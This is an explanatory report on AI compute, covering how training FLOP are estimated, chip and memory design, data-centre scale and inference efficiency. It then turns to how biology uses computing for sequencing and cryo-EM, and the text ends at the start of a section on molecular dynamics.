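# Chips, data centres and the pace of progress in AI and biotechnology

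## What compute is and what the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute is the amount of calculation a developer has available or uses on a task. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which work together in large data centres. AI companies use it to build systems such as chatbots and to run them for the public. Biologists do a growing part of their work on the same kinds of chip, using programs that predict the shapes of proteins and models that learn from DNA.

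Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, more than on anything else (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Spending this much is partly a bet that more compute makes better AI, and researchers disagree about how good a bet it is. A similar question arises in biology, where a computer's predictions must also hold up in cells, animals and patients.

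### What a neural network computes

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers that encodes a sentence, an image or a stretch of DNA. It multiplies the list by a large table of numbers, called a matrix, adjusts the result slightly and passes it on to the next matrix, often through dozens of layers. The numbers in the matrices are the network's parameters, which hold what it has learned. A deep learning model is "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter that Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote for the 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

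In a small example, the input is three numbers and the table has two rows of three. For each row, the machine multiplies each entry by the matching input number and adds up the products. The two rows take six multiplications and four additions, or ten operations for the table's six parameters. As tables grow, the count approaches two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and engineers use that round figure.

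Each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures the speed of a machine. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second, in the 16-bit number format common in AI training.

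### From parameters to training compute

A new network starts with random parameters, so its predictions are useless. During training, it works through a vast set of examples split into small pieces called tokens, which are word fragments in a text model and single DNA letters in some genome models. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it.

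The cost of this follows from the two-operations rule. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives it for a single layer with n parameters. The forward pass, in which the layer turns its input into an output, costs 2n FLOP for each token. The program then works backwards from the error and makes two further calculations at the layer. One finds how far the layer's input contributed to the error, so that the correction can continue to the layer before it, and costs 2n. The other finds how far each parameter contributed, and costs another 2n. The total is 6n per token, which for a whole network gives

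**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.**

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts training compute the same way, with two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass, multiplied by three to include the backward pass. Running a trained network requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives both this figure and the 6 × parameters × tokens for training.

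Evo 2, a model that learned from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life, makes a good worked example. Its largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens, according to Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. So

6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which matches the team's own estimate. The tokens here are everything the network processed, repeats included, since the dataset itself holds only 8.84 trillion DNA letters. For comparison, the team's figure for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is 3.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much.

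The rule fits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For designs that send each token through only part of the network, the parameter count should include only active parameters, which is how *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it. The Chinese language model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so using the larger number would overstate its training compute 18-fold. The rule also leaves out the compute needed to compare a passage's tokens with one another, which in most language models grows with the square of the passage's length. Brixi and colleagues likewise ignored passage length in their estimate, although Evo 2 can take in a million DNA letters at once.

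### From a chip to a data centre

A single H100 chip running at its peak speed would need about 72 years to train Evo 2. An ordinary laptop processor would need far longer. It is designed to follow long chains of varied instructions, and it uses much of its energy fetching data and determining which instruction to run next.

An accelerator gives up most of that flexibility in exchange for speed at one kind of arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's accelerator, the TPU, as essentially a matrix-multiplying unit with a stack of fast memory attached. In a 2025 talk on the TPU's design, Norm Jouppi explained that the chip has a grid of 256 by 256 simple circuits that multiply and add, and that numbers flow from one circuit to its neighbour without returning to memory. This lets the chip reuse each number it fetches more than a hundred times, he said,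 and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU, another kind of accelerator. GPUs began as graphics chips and now have matrix circuits of their own.

A server joins a few accelerators to an ordinary processor that feeds them work. In Google's version, four TPUs share a tray. Thousands of linked servers make an AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a system on a single campus, with chips suited to training large models, that was at least 1% as fast as the world's leading system when it opened. A data centre is the site that houses such machines, with its power supply and cooling, and a hyperscale data centre is a very large one that a cloud or AI company runs or rents. The distinction between supercomputer and data centre is fading at the largest sites, because one machine may fill a whole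 site. These sites now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Since data centres hold a mixture of chips, Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

The table below compares these machines. The speeds come from How To Scale Your Model, Pilz and colleagues, and Epoch AI, and the last column is Evo 2's 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP divided by each speed.

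| Level | Example | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to train Evo 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One Nvidia H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 72 years |
| Server | Four TPU v5p chips on a tray | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 39 years |
| Supercomputer | TPU v5p "pod" of 8,960 chips | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5 days |
| Leading supercomputer of March 2025 | xAI's Colossus, 200,000 chips | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3 hours |
| Hyperscale data centre | Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 25 minutes |

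Real training runs take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main stage of training reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed on the Nvidia chips they consider. At those rates, training would take three to seven times as long as the table shows, even if the work were divided perfectly among the chips.

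### Training, inference and experiments

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model, inference compute runs it each time a customer asks a question, and experiment compute tests research ideas. The experiments include small trial runs, designs that fail, and models that nobody outside the company sees.

Popular accounts tend to leave out experiments, though experiments seem to cost more than the final training runs of well-known models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6% of it. The rest went on experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. This evidence is thin because it covers only three companies,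 has wide margins of error and, for OpenAI, rests on Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

Inference is the other large use of the chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, whereas research and development had the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025.

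The uses overlap. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many answers to a problem, and the training program then adjusts it towards the answers that scored well. Writing the answers is the same calculation as inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to write each token of an answer, another through a reference copy of the model, and a full training step. The total is about 10 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in ordinary training.

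All this limits what a single training figure can show. The figure for Evo 2, 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excludes the compute used to train smaller versions and to run the comparisons that helped the team choose its data and design.

### How far compute has grown

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it doubles about every six months and grows more than a billionfold over fifteen years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown a little faster, at five-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data.

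The machines themselves grew more slowly. Between 2019 and 2025 the speed of the leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this about equally to the number of chips in each machine and the speed of each chip, which both rose 1.6-fold a year. Developers made up some of the difference by training for longer. Hardware costs and power needs both roughly doubled every year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, contained about $7 billion worth of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

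Summit belonged to a government laboratory and Colossus to a company, and ownership across the field shifted in the same direction. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues consider the distribution broadly representative, but they have little data on Google's TPUs because Google seldom publicises them, so the true company share may well be higher.

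AI developers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, out of a total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. Scientists outside the companies can also rent chips or find a partner that has them. Evo 2, for example, came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its authors include staff from several universities and Nvidia.

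### Three views and five questions

The dispute is about the bottleneck, meaning the input whose scarcity holds back the whole process, so that more of everything else adds little.

Some hold that compute determines how fast AI improves. In their view, AI has improved mainly because developers trained larger models on more data with more chips, and it will keep improving about as fast as the supply of chips and electricity allows.

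Others think better methods matter most, because they let the same chips achieve more. Once AI systems can do most of the research that finds such methods, progress could accelerate even without new data centres.

A third group emphasizes experiments and clinical trials, which decide whether an idea is right. Faster computers don't make cells grow or patients respond any faster, so they mostly produce more candidates that have to wait for testing.

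A person can combine these views, and might think that compute limits AI while trials limit medicine. The views part on five questions:

1. How much of AI's improvement so far came from more compute, and how much from better methods?
2. Can AI research speed up on a fixed stock of chips, or would automated researchers soon run short of compute for their experiments?
3. Can the supply of compute keep growing at its recent rate?
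4. Do larger biological models work better, as larger language models have done?
5. Does faster computation bring new medicines to patients sooner?

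## How chips and data centres produce compute

A data centre turns electricity into calculations through a long chain of parts, from switches a few dozen nanometres across to cooling plant the size of a warehouse. The slowest part limits the rest. Engineers have improved almost all of these parts over the past decade, but at different rates, and a chip's peak speed has become a poor guide to how much useful work it does.

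### Transistors and parallel arithmetic

A transistor is an electrical switch made in silicon. A handful of transistors can combine two binary digits, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. Factories print transistors by the billion on thin round slices of silicon called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across, and then cut the wafers into chips. Design alone takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips.

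Smaller transistors help because more fit on the same piece of silicon and each needs less energy to switch. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors, while its H100, from 2022, has 80 billion on a slightly smaller piece of silicon.

Until about 2005, designers used smaller transistors mainly to speed up a chip's clock, the regular pulse that times each step. Much faster clocks would now overheat the chip, so designers of accelerators use the extra transistors that fit on it to add arithmetic units, which all work at the same time. This suits neural networks because they rely on matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product can be calculated independently.

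The H100's peak speed shows how far designers have taken this. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can complete 4,096 operations per tick of the clock in 16-bit arithmetic, and the clock ticks up to 1.83 billion times a second. So

132 × 4,096 × (1.83 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

A good desktop processor has a clock more than twice as fast as the H100's, but it completes about a thousand operations per cycle, while the H100 completes half a million.

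### Shorter numbers

A chip stores a number as a row of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Software recovers some of the lost precision by storing a shared scale factor with every group of 16 numbers, so the same 4-bit values can represent very small numbers in one group and large ones in another.

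Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, much as long multiplication by hand takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers but only four for two two-digit numbers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and travel faster over the same wires. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Developers found that neural networks tolerate the lost precision well, and common formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. There is little or no room to shrink them further, so chipmakers can't rely on this source of speed for much longer.

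The choice of number format also matters when comparing chips. Nvidia lists its 2024 B200 chip at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, twice that in 8-bit and four times that in 4-bit. Comparing the B200's 4-bit speed with an older chip's 16-bit speed therefore overstates the speedup by a factor of four.

### Memory and packaging

The arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of a large model, so the processor has to fetch the parameters from separate memory chips. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another with vertical wires running through the stack. Its speed comes mostly from the number of wires. One stack of the kind in the B200 has 1,024 data wires, each carrying about 8 billion bits a second, or roughly one terabyte (10¹² bytes) a second in total. The B200 has eight stacks, which together provide the bandwidth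 of 8 terabytes a second that Hart (2026) gives in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*.

The thousands of wires between a processor and its memory have to be very fine and very short, and an ordinary circuit board can't hold them. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with wiring almost as fine as a chip's own. Advanced packaging also gets round a limit on chip size. The machines that print chips can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's H100 covers 814. For the B200, Nvidia put two processors of nearly the maximum size in one package and joined them with a link of 10 terabytes a second, which is fast enough for software to treat them as a single chip.

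An accelerator consists of a processor, memory, packaging and a board. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers spent about $53 billion on these components in 2025, excluding networks, cooling and buildings. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component and, like packaging, has at times been in short supply.

### Why memory speed often limits a chip

A chip can't multiply numbers that haven't arrived. How fast it runs on a given task depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it fetches:

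**attainable speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).**

In the roofline model, a chip's speed is limited by either its arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth. For the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, the two limits meet at (2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ÷ (8 × 10¹² bytes per second), or about 280 operations per byte. Programs that do fewer operations per byte are limited by memory bandwidth and leave some of the arithmetic units idle, while those that do more are limited by the arithmetic rate.

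Training usually performs more operations per byte than the break-even figure. Suppose a layer has a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters and the chip processes 8,192 tokens together. At two operations per parameter per token, the multiplication takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10¹², operations. The chip must read the parameters and inputs and write the outputs. Each of these three is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 two-byte numbers, so the total is about 400 million bytes. That is about 2,700 operations per byte, nearly ten times the break-even figure. At peak speed, the arithmetic takes 0.49 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 0.05 milliseconds, and the chip can do much of the fetching while it calculates.

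By contrast, a chip runs far below its peak speed when a model generates an answer for one person. The model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and just fits in a B200's memory. For every token, the chip reads all 140 gigabytes and performs 2 × 70 billion operations, or one operation per byte. This limits it to 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 0.4% of its peak. Reading the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic alone would take 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most about 57 tokens a second. A chip with ten times as many arithmetic units and the same memory would be no faster at this task.

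Operators improve on this by serving many people at once. The chip then reads each parameter once and uses it for a hundred or more conversations, so it performs more operations per byte. This is why a chip's total output is highest when it serves many clients together, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. However, each client gets a slower answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, a recent Nvidia rack of 72 accelerators, produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 requests at once, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. Nine requests in ten received their first token within 9.2 seconds under the heavy load, and within a fifth of a second under the light one.

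Long conversations need additional memory. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes. A B200 that already holds the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters has room for only one such conversation, but it would need to process hundreds at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

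Such conversations are now common, because companies use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and keep the record of earlier steps in context. A single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter cited by Nvidia (2026). *Heterogeneous Computing*, a paper from January 2026, finds that the amount of arithmetic agent tasks require per unit of memory bandwidth and per unit of memory capacity varies substantially with the use and the model's design. This makes it hard to build one chip that suits all agents, and some designers now make separate chips for separate parts of the work.

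### What made each generation faster

The table uses Nvidia's specifications to roughly split the gains over its last two full changes of chip design before Vera Rubin. Multiplying the rows for silicon area, transistor density, and clock and circuit design gives the gain in 16-bit speed. Shorter number formats multiply speed further for work that can use them.

| Source of gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 |
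|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | about the same | ×2 |
| Transistors per unit of area | ×1.5 | ×1.3 |
| Clock speed and circuit design | ×2.1 | ×0.9 |
| **Peak 16-bit speed** | **×3.2** | **×2.3** |
| New shorter format | ×2 (8-bit) | ×2 (4-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | ×1.6 | ×2.4 |
| Power | ×1.8 | ×1.4 |

The entry for clock and circuit design is the part of the gain that area and density don't explain. For the H100, a faster clock accounts for a factor of 1.3, and the rest of this entry came mainly from using a larger share of the transistors for matrix arithmetic. The 3.2-fold total agrees with the conversion rate in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, which counts 147,645 A100s as 46,554 H100-equivalents.

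Most of the B200's gain came instead from using twice as much silicon, and each transistor did slightly less 16-bit arithmetic than before. Doubling the silicon raises the cost of making the chip, so buyers benefit less than if the same gain had come from higher transistor density.

Memory bandwidth has a separate row because it limits how much of the peak speed a task can reach, not the peak itself. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed grew about twice as fast as bandwidth, so the break-even point rose from roughly 150 operations per byte to nearly 300. That trend stopped with the B200, whose bandwidth grew slightly more than its arithmetic speed.

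Vera Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation, shows that large steps are still possible. It was 95% faster than the GB300, an improved version of the B200's design, in the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry test of inference speed (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026).

### Compute per dollar

Faster chips have also become much more expensive. Nvidia's top model cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. But Epoch AI estimates that the later chip performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, which determines how much compute a budget can buy.

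According to Epoch AI, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, grew to a majority of new spending. One flat stretch and one jump are a weak basis for a trend, and the annual figure would change noticeably if the period began or ended a year later. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has grown 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

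Cheaper computation explains less than half of the recent growth in supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year.

Buyers keep using old chips after better ones appear. Epoch AI analysed leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips can still handle smaller models and inference, so a data centre company usually runs several generations at once.

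### From a rack to a whole site

The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so operators divide them among several chips. One method gives each chip a slice of every matrix. The chips multiply their slices, then exchange partial results before the next layer can begin. A model may have a hundred layers and write dozens of tokens a second, so the exchanges happen thousands of times a second. Slow links would leave the chips idle most of the time.

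Nvidia connects 72 accelerators in a single rack through dedicated switches and copper cables. In the Blackwell version, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. This is less than a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth, but many times the roughly 0.05 to 0.1 terabytes a second that an ordinary data centre network gives each chip. The rack has more than 13 terabytes of combined memory, enough for a very large model and many long conversations. In the H100's generation, the usual server joined only eight chips this way.

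Optical fibres and several layers of switches connect the racks across the site. Engineers arrange the work so that the slower links carry less data. In training, each group of racks usually holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The groups need to combine their corrections to the parameters only once per step, which may last several seconds.

One slow or broken part can hold up an entire training run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, most of them from faulty hardware. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 600,000 chips would stop about every five minutes unless software could work around the faults.

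Interruptions, slow links, memory limits and uneven division of the work reduce utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1. Denain and Wu assume a lower range, 15% to 35%, for companies' main training runs. Utilisation can be lower still during inference, as the example of the single conversation shows.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A current accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and a Blackwell rack with its processors and switches draws about 120 kilowatts in the floor space of a wardrobe. Air can't carry away that much heat from so small a space, so pipes bring liquid to metal plates on top of the chips, and pumps and chillers release the heat outdoors. This cooling equipment, the transformers and the backup supplies all use power too, so a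 site's total power is higher than that of its computing equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* notes.

Chips' energy efficiency has improved more slowly than their speed. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading supercomputers' performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. Total power use still grew because companies installed new chips faster than their efficiency improved.

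### What the largest site can do

According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. If its capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents came only from B200s, it would hold about 660,000 chips drawing 660 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

Six sites have held the record for computing capacity at a single data centre since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, led with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity has doubled about every seven months. The record for the electrical power of a site's computing equipment has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capacity has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so the record sites have been getting some 40% more computing power from each watt every year. More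 efficient chips account for most of this gain, and the rest of the growth in capacity required more electricity.

A simple estimate gives a sense of the scale. If each H100-equivalent runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a training run reaches 35% utilisation, then Colossus 2 would deliver

(1.5 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A December 2026 note by Our World in Data puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest published estimate for any model. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in three weeks.

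No company is likely to use the site this way. Keeping 35% utilisation across so many chips in a single run would be difficult, and the owner has other uses for them. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Even a developer with a site to itself would divide the chips among experiments, training runs and paying customers. Epoch AI points out that a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously run dozens of training jobs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The size of a site therefore gives an upper limit on the next model's training compute, and developers may stay well below it.

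### Why inference capacity grew faster than arithmetic

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic capacity, so they can miss improvements in memory and in communication between chips, which can also limit inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that includes all three. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

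At least part of this difference comes from hardware, since the index compares chips. Buyers moved from servers that link eight accelerators to racks that link 72, and from the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory to the GB300's 288. Both changes help with long conversations, but FLOP/s does not measure either of them.

Software determines how much of that potential an operator gets, and most of its methods reduce traffic to and from memory. The simplest is to keep an agent's key-value cache between steps, so the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation each time. When the caches outgrow the HBM, software can move idle ones to cheaper, slower memory and fetch them when the agent resumes. SemiAnalysis describes this technique as necessary for long conversations.

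Other methods also make use of idle arithmetic units, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* names two. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, discarding any that don't match its own choice. Checking five tokens this way requires reading the parameters once, instead of the five times needed to write them one by one. The second method, chunked prefill, cuts a long prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside the tokens that the chip is writing for other users. Reading a prompt is heavy on arithmetic, like training, because the model takes in many tokens together, so each kind of work uses capacity that the other leaves idle.

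Together, these methods can produce a large gain on unchanged chips. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improvements raised its results by up to 1.6-fold between two successive rounds of MLPerf. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a larger gain from using the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that serves a DeepSeek model. The new software reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same B200 chips. For one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, Hart reports that new versions of Nvidia's software cut the price of a million tokens on Blackwell chips from 11 cents to 2 within two months of the launch.

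Such gains vary with the model, the length of the conversations and the quality of the operator's original software, so they can't simply be multiplied together or added to the 4.6-fold figure. They also can't continue indefinitely on the same chip, because the roofline still applies. Once software has cut memory traffic enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, further speed has to come from fewer operations or better hardware.

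## What biology computes, and on which machines

The computing in modern AI is mostly matrix multiplication. Much of the computing in biology involves other tasks, such as matching strings of letters, comparing noisy images and adding up the forces between atoms. Some of these tasks gain little from the features that made AI chips fast. An important one, simulating how molecules move, runs best on a specialised machine that can do almost nothing else.

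### Reading and assembling DNA

Most sequencing machines read DNA as short fragments in no particular order, and software then works out where each fragment belongs. NHGRI, the National Human Genome Research Institute in the United States, assumes 30-fold coverage for a human genome read in fragments of 75 to 150 letters. This means that the machine reads each position about 30 times on average, so correct readings can outvote errors. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so with 150-letter fragments the software takes in

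(3 × 10⁹) × 30 ÷ 150 = 600 million fragments.

For most human samples, software compares the DNA fragments with an existing reference genome. The standard way to compare two strings is to fill in a grid, with one cell for each pair of letters, and find the path through it with the fewest mismatches and gaps. Comparing every fragment with the whole reference would take 2.7 × 10²⁰ cells. Programs avoid this with an index that lists where each short string occurs in the reference. They look up a few pieces of a fragment and fill in a grid only where those pieces match. If one grid of 150 by 150 cells is enough for each fragment, the total falls to 1.35 × 10¹³. This method reduces the work by a factor of 20 million, which is far more than any chip has improved.

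The software then sorts the fragments and lists the places where the sample differs from the reference, usually four or five million. The whole job takes about 30 hours on a conventional server and less than half an hour on one with eight Nvidia A100s. Filling in grids makes little use of matrix circuits, so Nvidia gave the H100 separate instructions for it. A species without a reference genome needs more coverage and computing, because the software has to assemble the sequence from overlaps between fragments.

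### Why sequencing became cheap

Sequencing a human genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, which uses NHGRI's data. That is a fall of about 180,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would mean a little over a 1,000-fold increase in the same period.

The timing shows that better chips can't be the main reason sequencing costs fell so quickly. Costs began falling much faster than Moore's law would predict in January 2008, when the centres that NHGRI funds switched to a new kind of machine, and nothing comparable happened to chips that year. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reports that the cost per genome fell from around $3 million that January to around $750,000 in October.

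The main changes were in the chemistry and the optics. A typical machine using the older Sanger method sent DNA through 96 thin tubes. Illumina, which came to dominate the market, instead fixes many millions of fragments to a glass surface and copies each into a small cluster. The machine washes fluorescent letters over the surface, and one letter attaches to each growing strand. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster identifies its letter. Another chemical step removes the dye so that the next letter can attach. Each cycle therefore reads one letter of every fragment.

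Semiconductors contributed too. The camera's sensor is a chip, newer glass surfaces have tiny wells made with chip-manufacturing techniques, and a computer turns the photographs into letters. The contributions of semiconductors and chemistry can't be cleanly separated, because the chemistry would be of little use without a way to record billions of spots.

Some sequencers don't use a camera. Ion Torrent's machines, which went on sale around 2010, detect the hydrogen ion that a DNA strand releases when a letter attaches. A transistor under each well senses the change in acidity, so the sensor is itself a chip. The number of wells on the chip rose from about one million to 165 million in roughly two years. Even so, Illumina's optical machines kept most of the market. Ion Torrent's machines had trouble counting long runs of the same letter, and more transistors couldn't fix that. Oxford Nanopore's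 machines pass DNA through a microscopic pore while a chip measures the electric current. They can read far longer fragments, which makes assembly easier.

The fall in cost has since slowed. NHGRI's figure fell from about $1,250 in late 2015 to $525 in 2022, a much slower decline than Moore's law would predict. DataHub's price of $200 for 2023 is not comparable, because it was Illumina's figure for materials at full capacity, while NHGRI also counts labour, equipment and overheads. NHGRI leaves out assembly, alignment and interpretation. As sequencing has become cheaper, computing has come to make up a larger share of the full cost of a genome.

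### Reconstructing molecules from images

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) reveals the shapes of proteins and larger molecular machines. Researchers freeze a thin film of water that contains many copies of a molecule and photograph it with a beam of electrons. A strong beam would destroy the molecules, so they use a weak one, which makes the images very noisy. Each copy also lies at an unknown angle. Software combines perhaps 100,000 of these small images into a three-dimensional map, and researchers then fit the atoms into it.

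The software begins with a rough guess at the shape and calculates how it would look from thousands of angles. It compares each microscope image with each of these views, estimates the image's viewing angle, and combines the images into a better shape. It then repeats the process. With 100,000 images and 37,000 possible orientations, one round takes 3.7 billion comparisons, before the software allows for images that are off centre.

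Nvidia timed one such calculation, on the ribosome of a malaria parasite, with the widely used program RELION. It took 8,981 seconds on a server with two ordinary processors and 2,355 seconds on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Based on the chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, the H200 run used at most 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tiny amount compared with AI training. A second H200 nearly halved the time, but going from two to four saved only another 15%. The limit is probably some part of the job that can't be split among the chips, perhaps reading images from disk.

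A complete project repeats such calculations many times and can take days on a workstation, while preparing a good sample can take months. The great improvement in cryo-EM in the early 2010s also owed much to a new sensor chip that registers electrons directly instead of first converting them to light.

### Simulating molecular motion

A cryo-EM map shows a molecule standing still, but many drugs work by changing how a protein moves. Molecular dynamics simulation calculates the path of every atom, including those in the surrounding water, from their starting positions and a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between them. D. E. Shaw Research's *Core Technologies* describes the technique as a "computational microscope".

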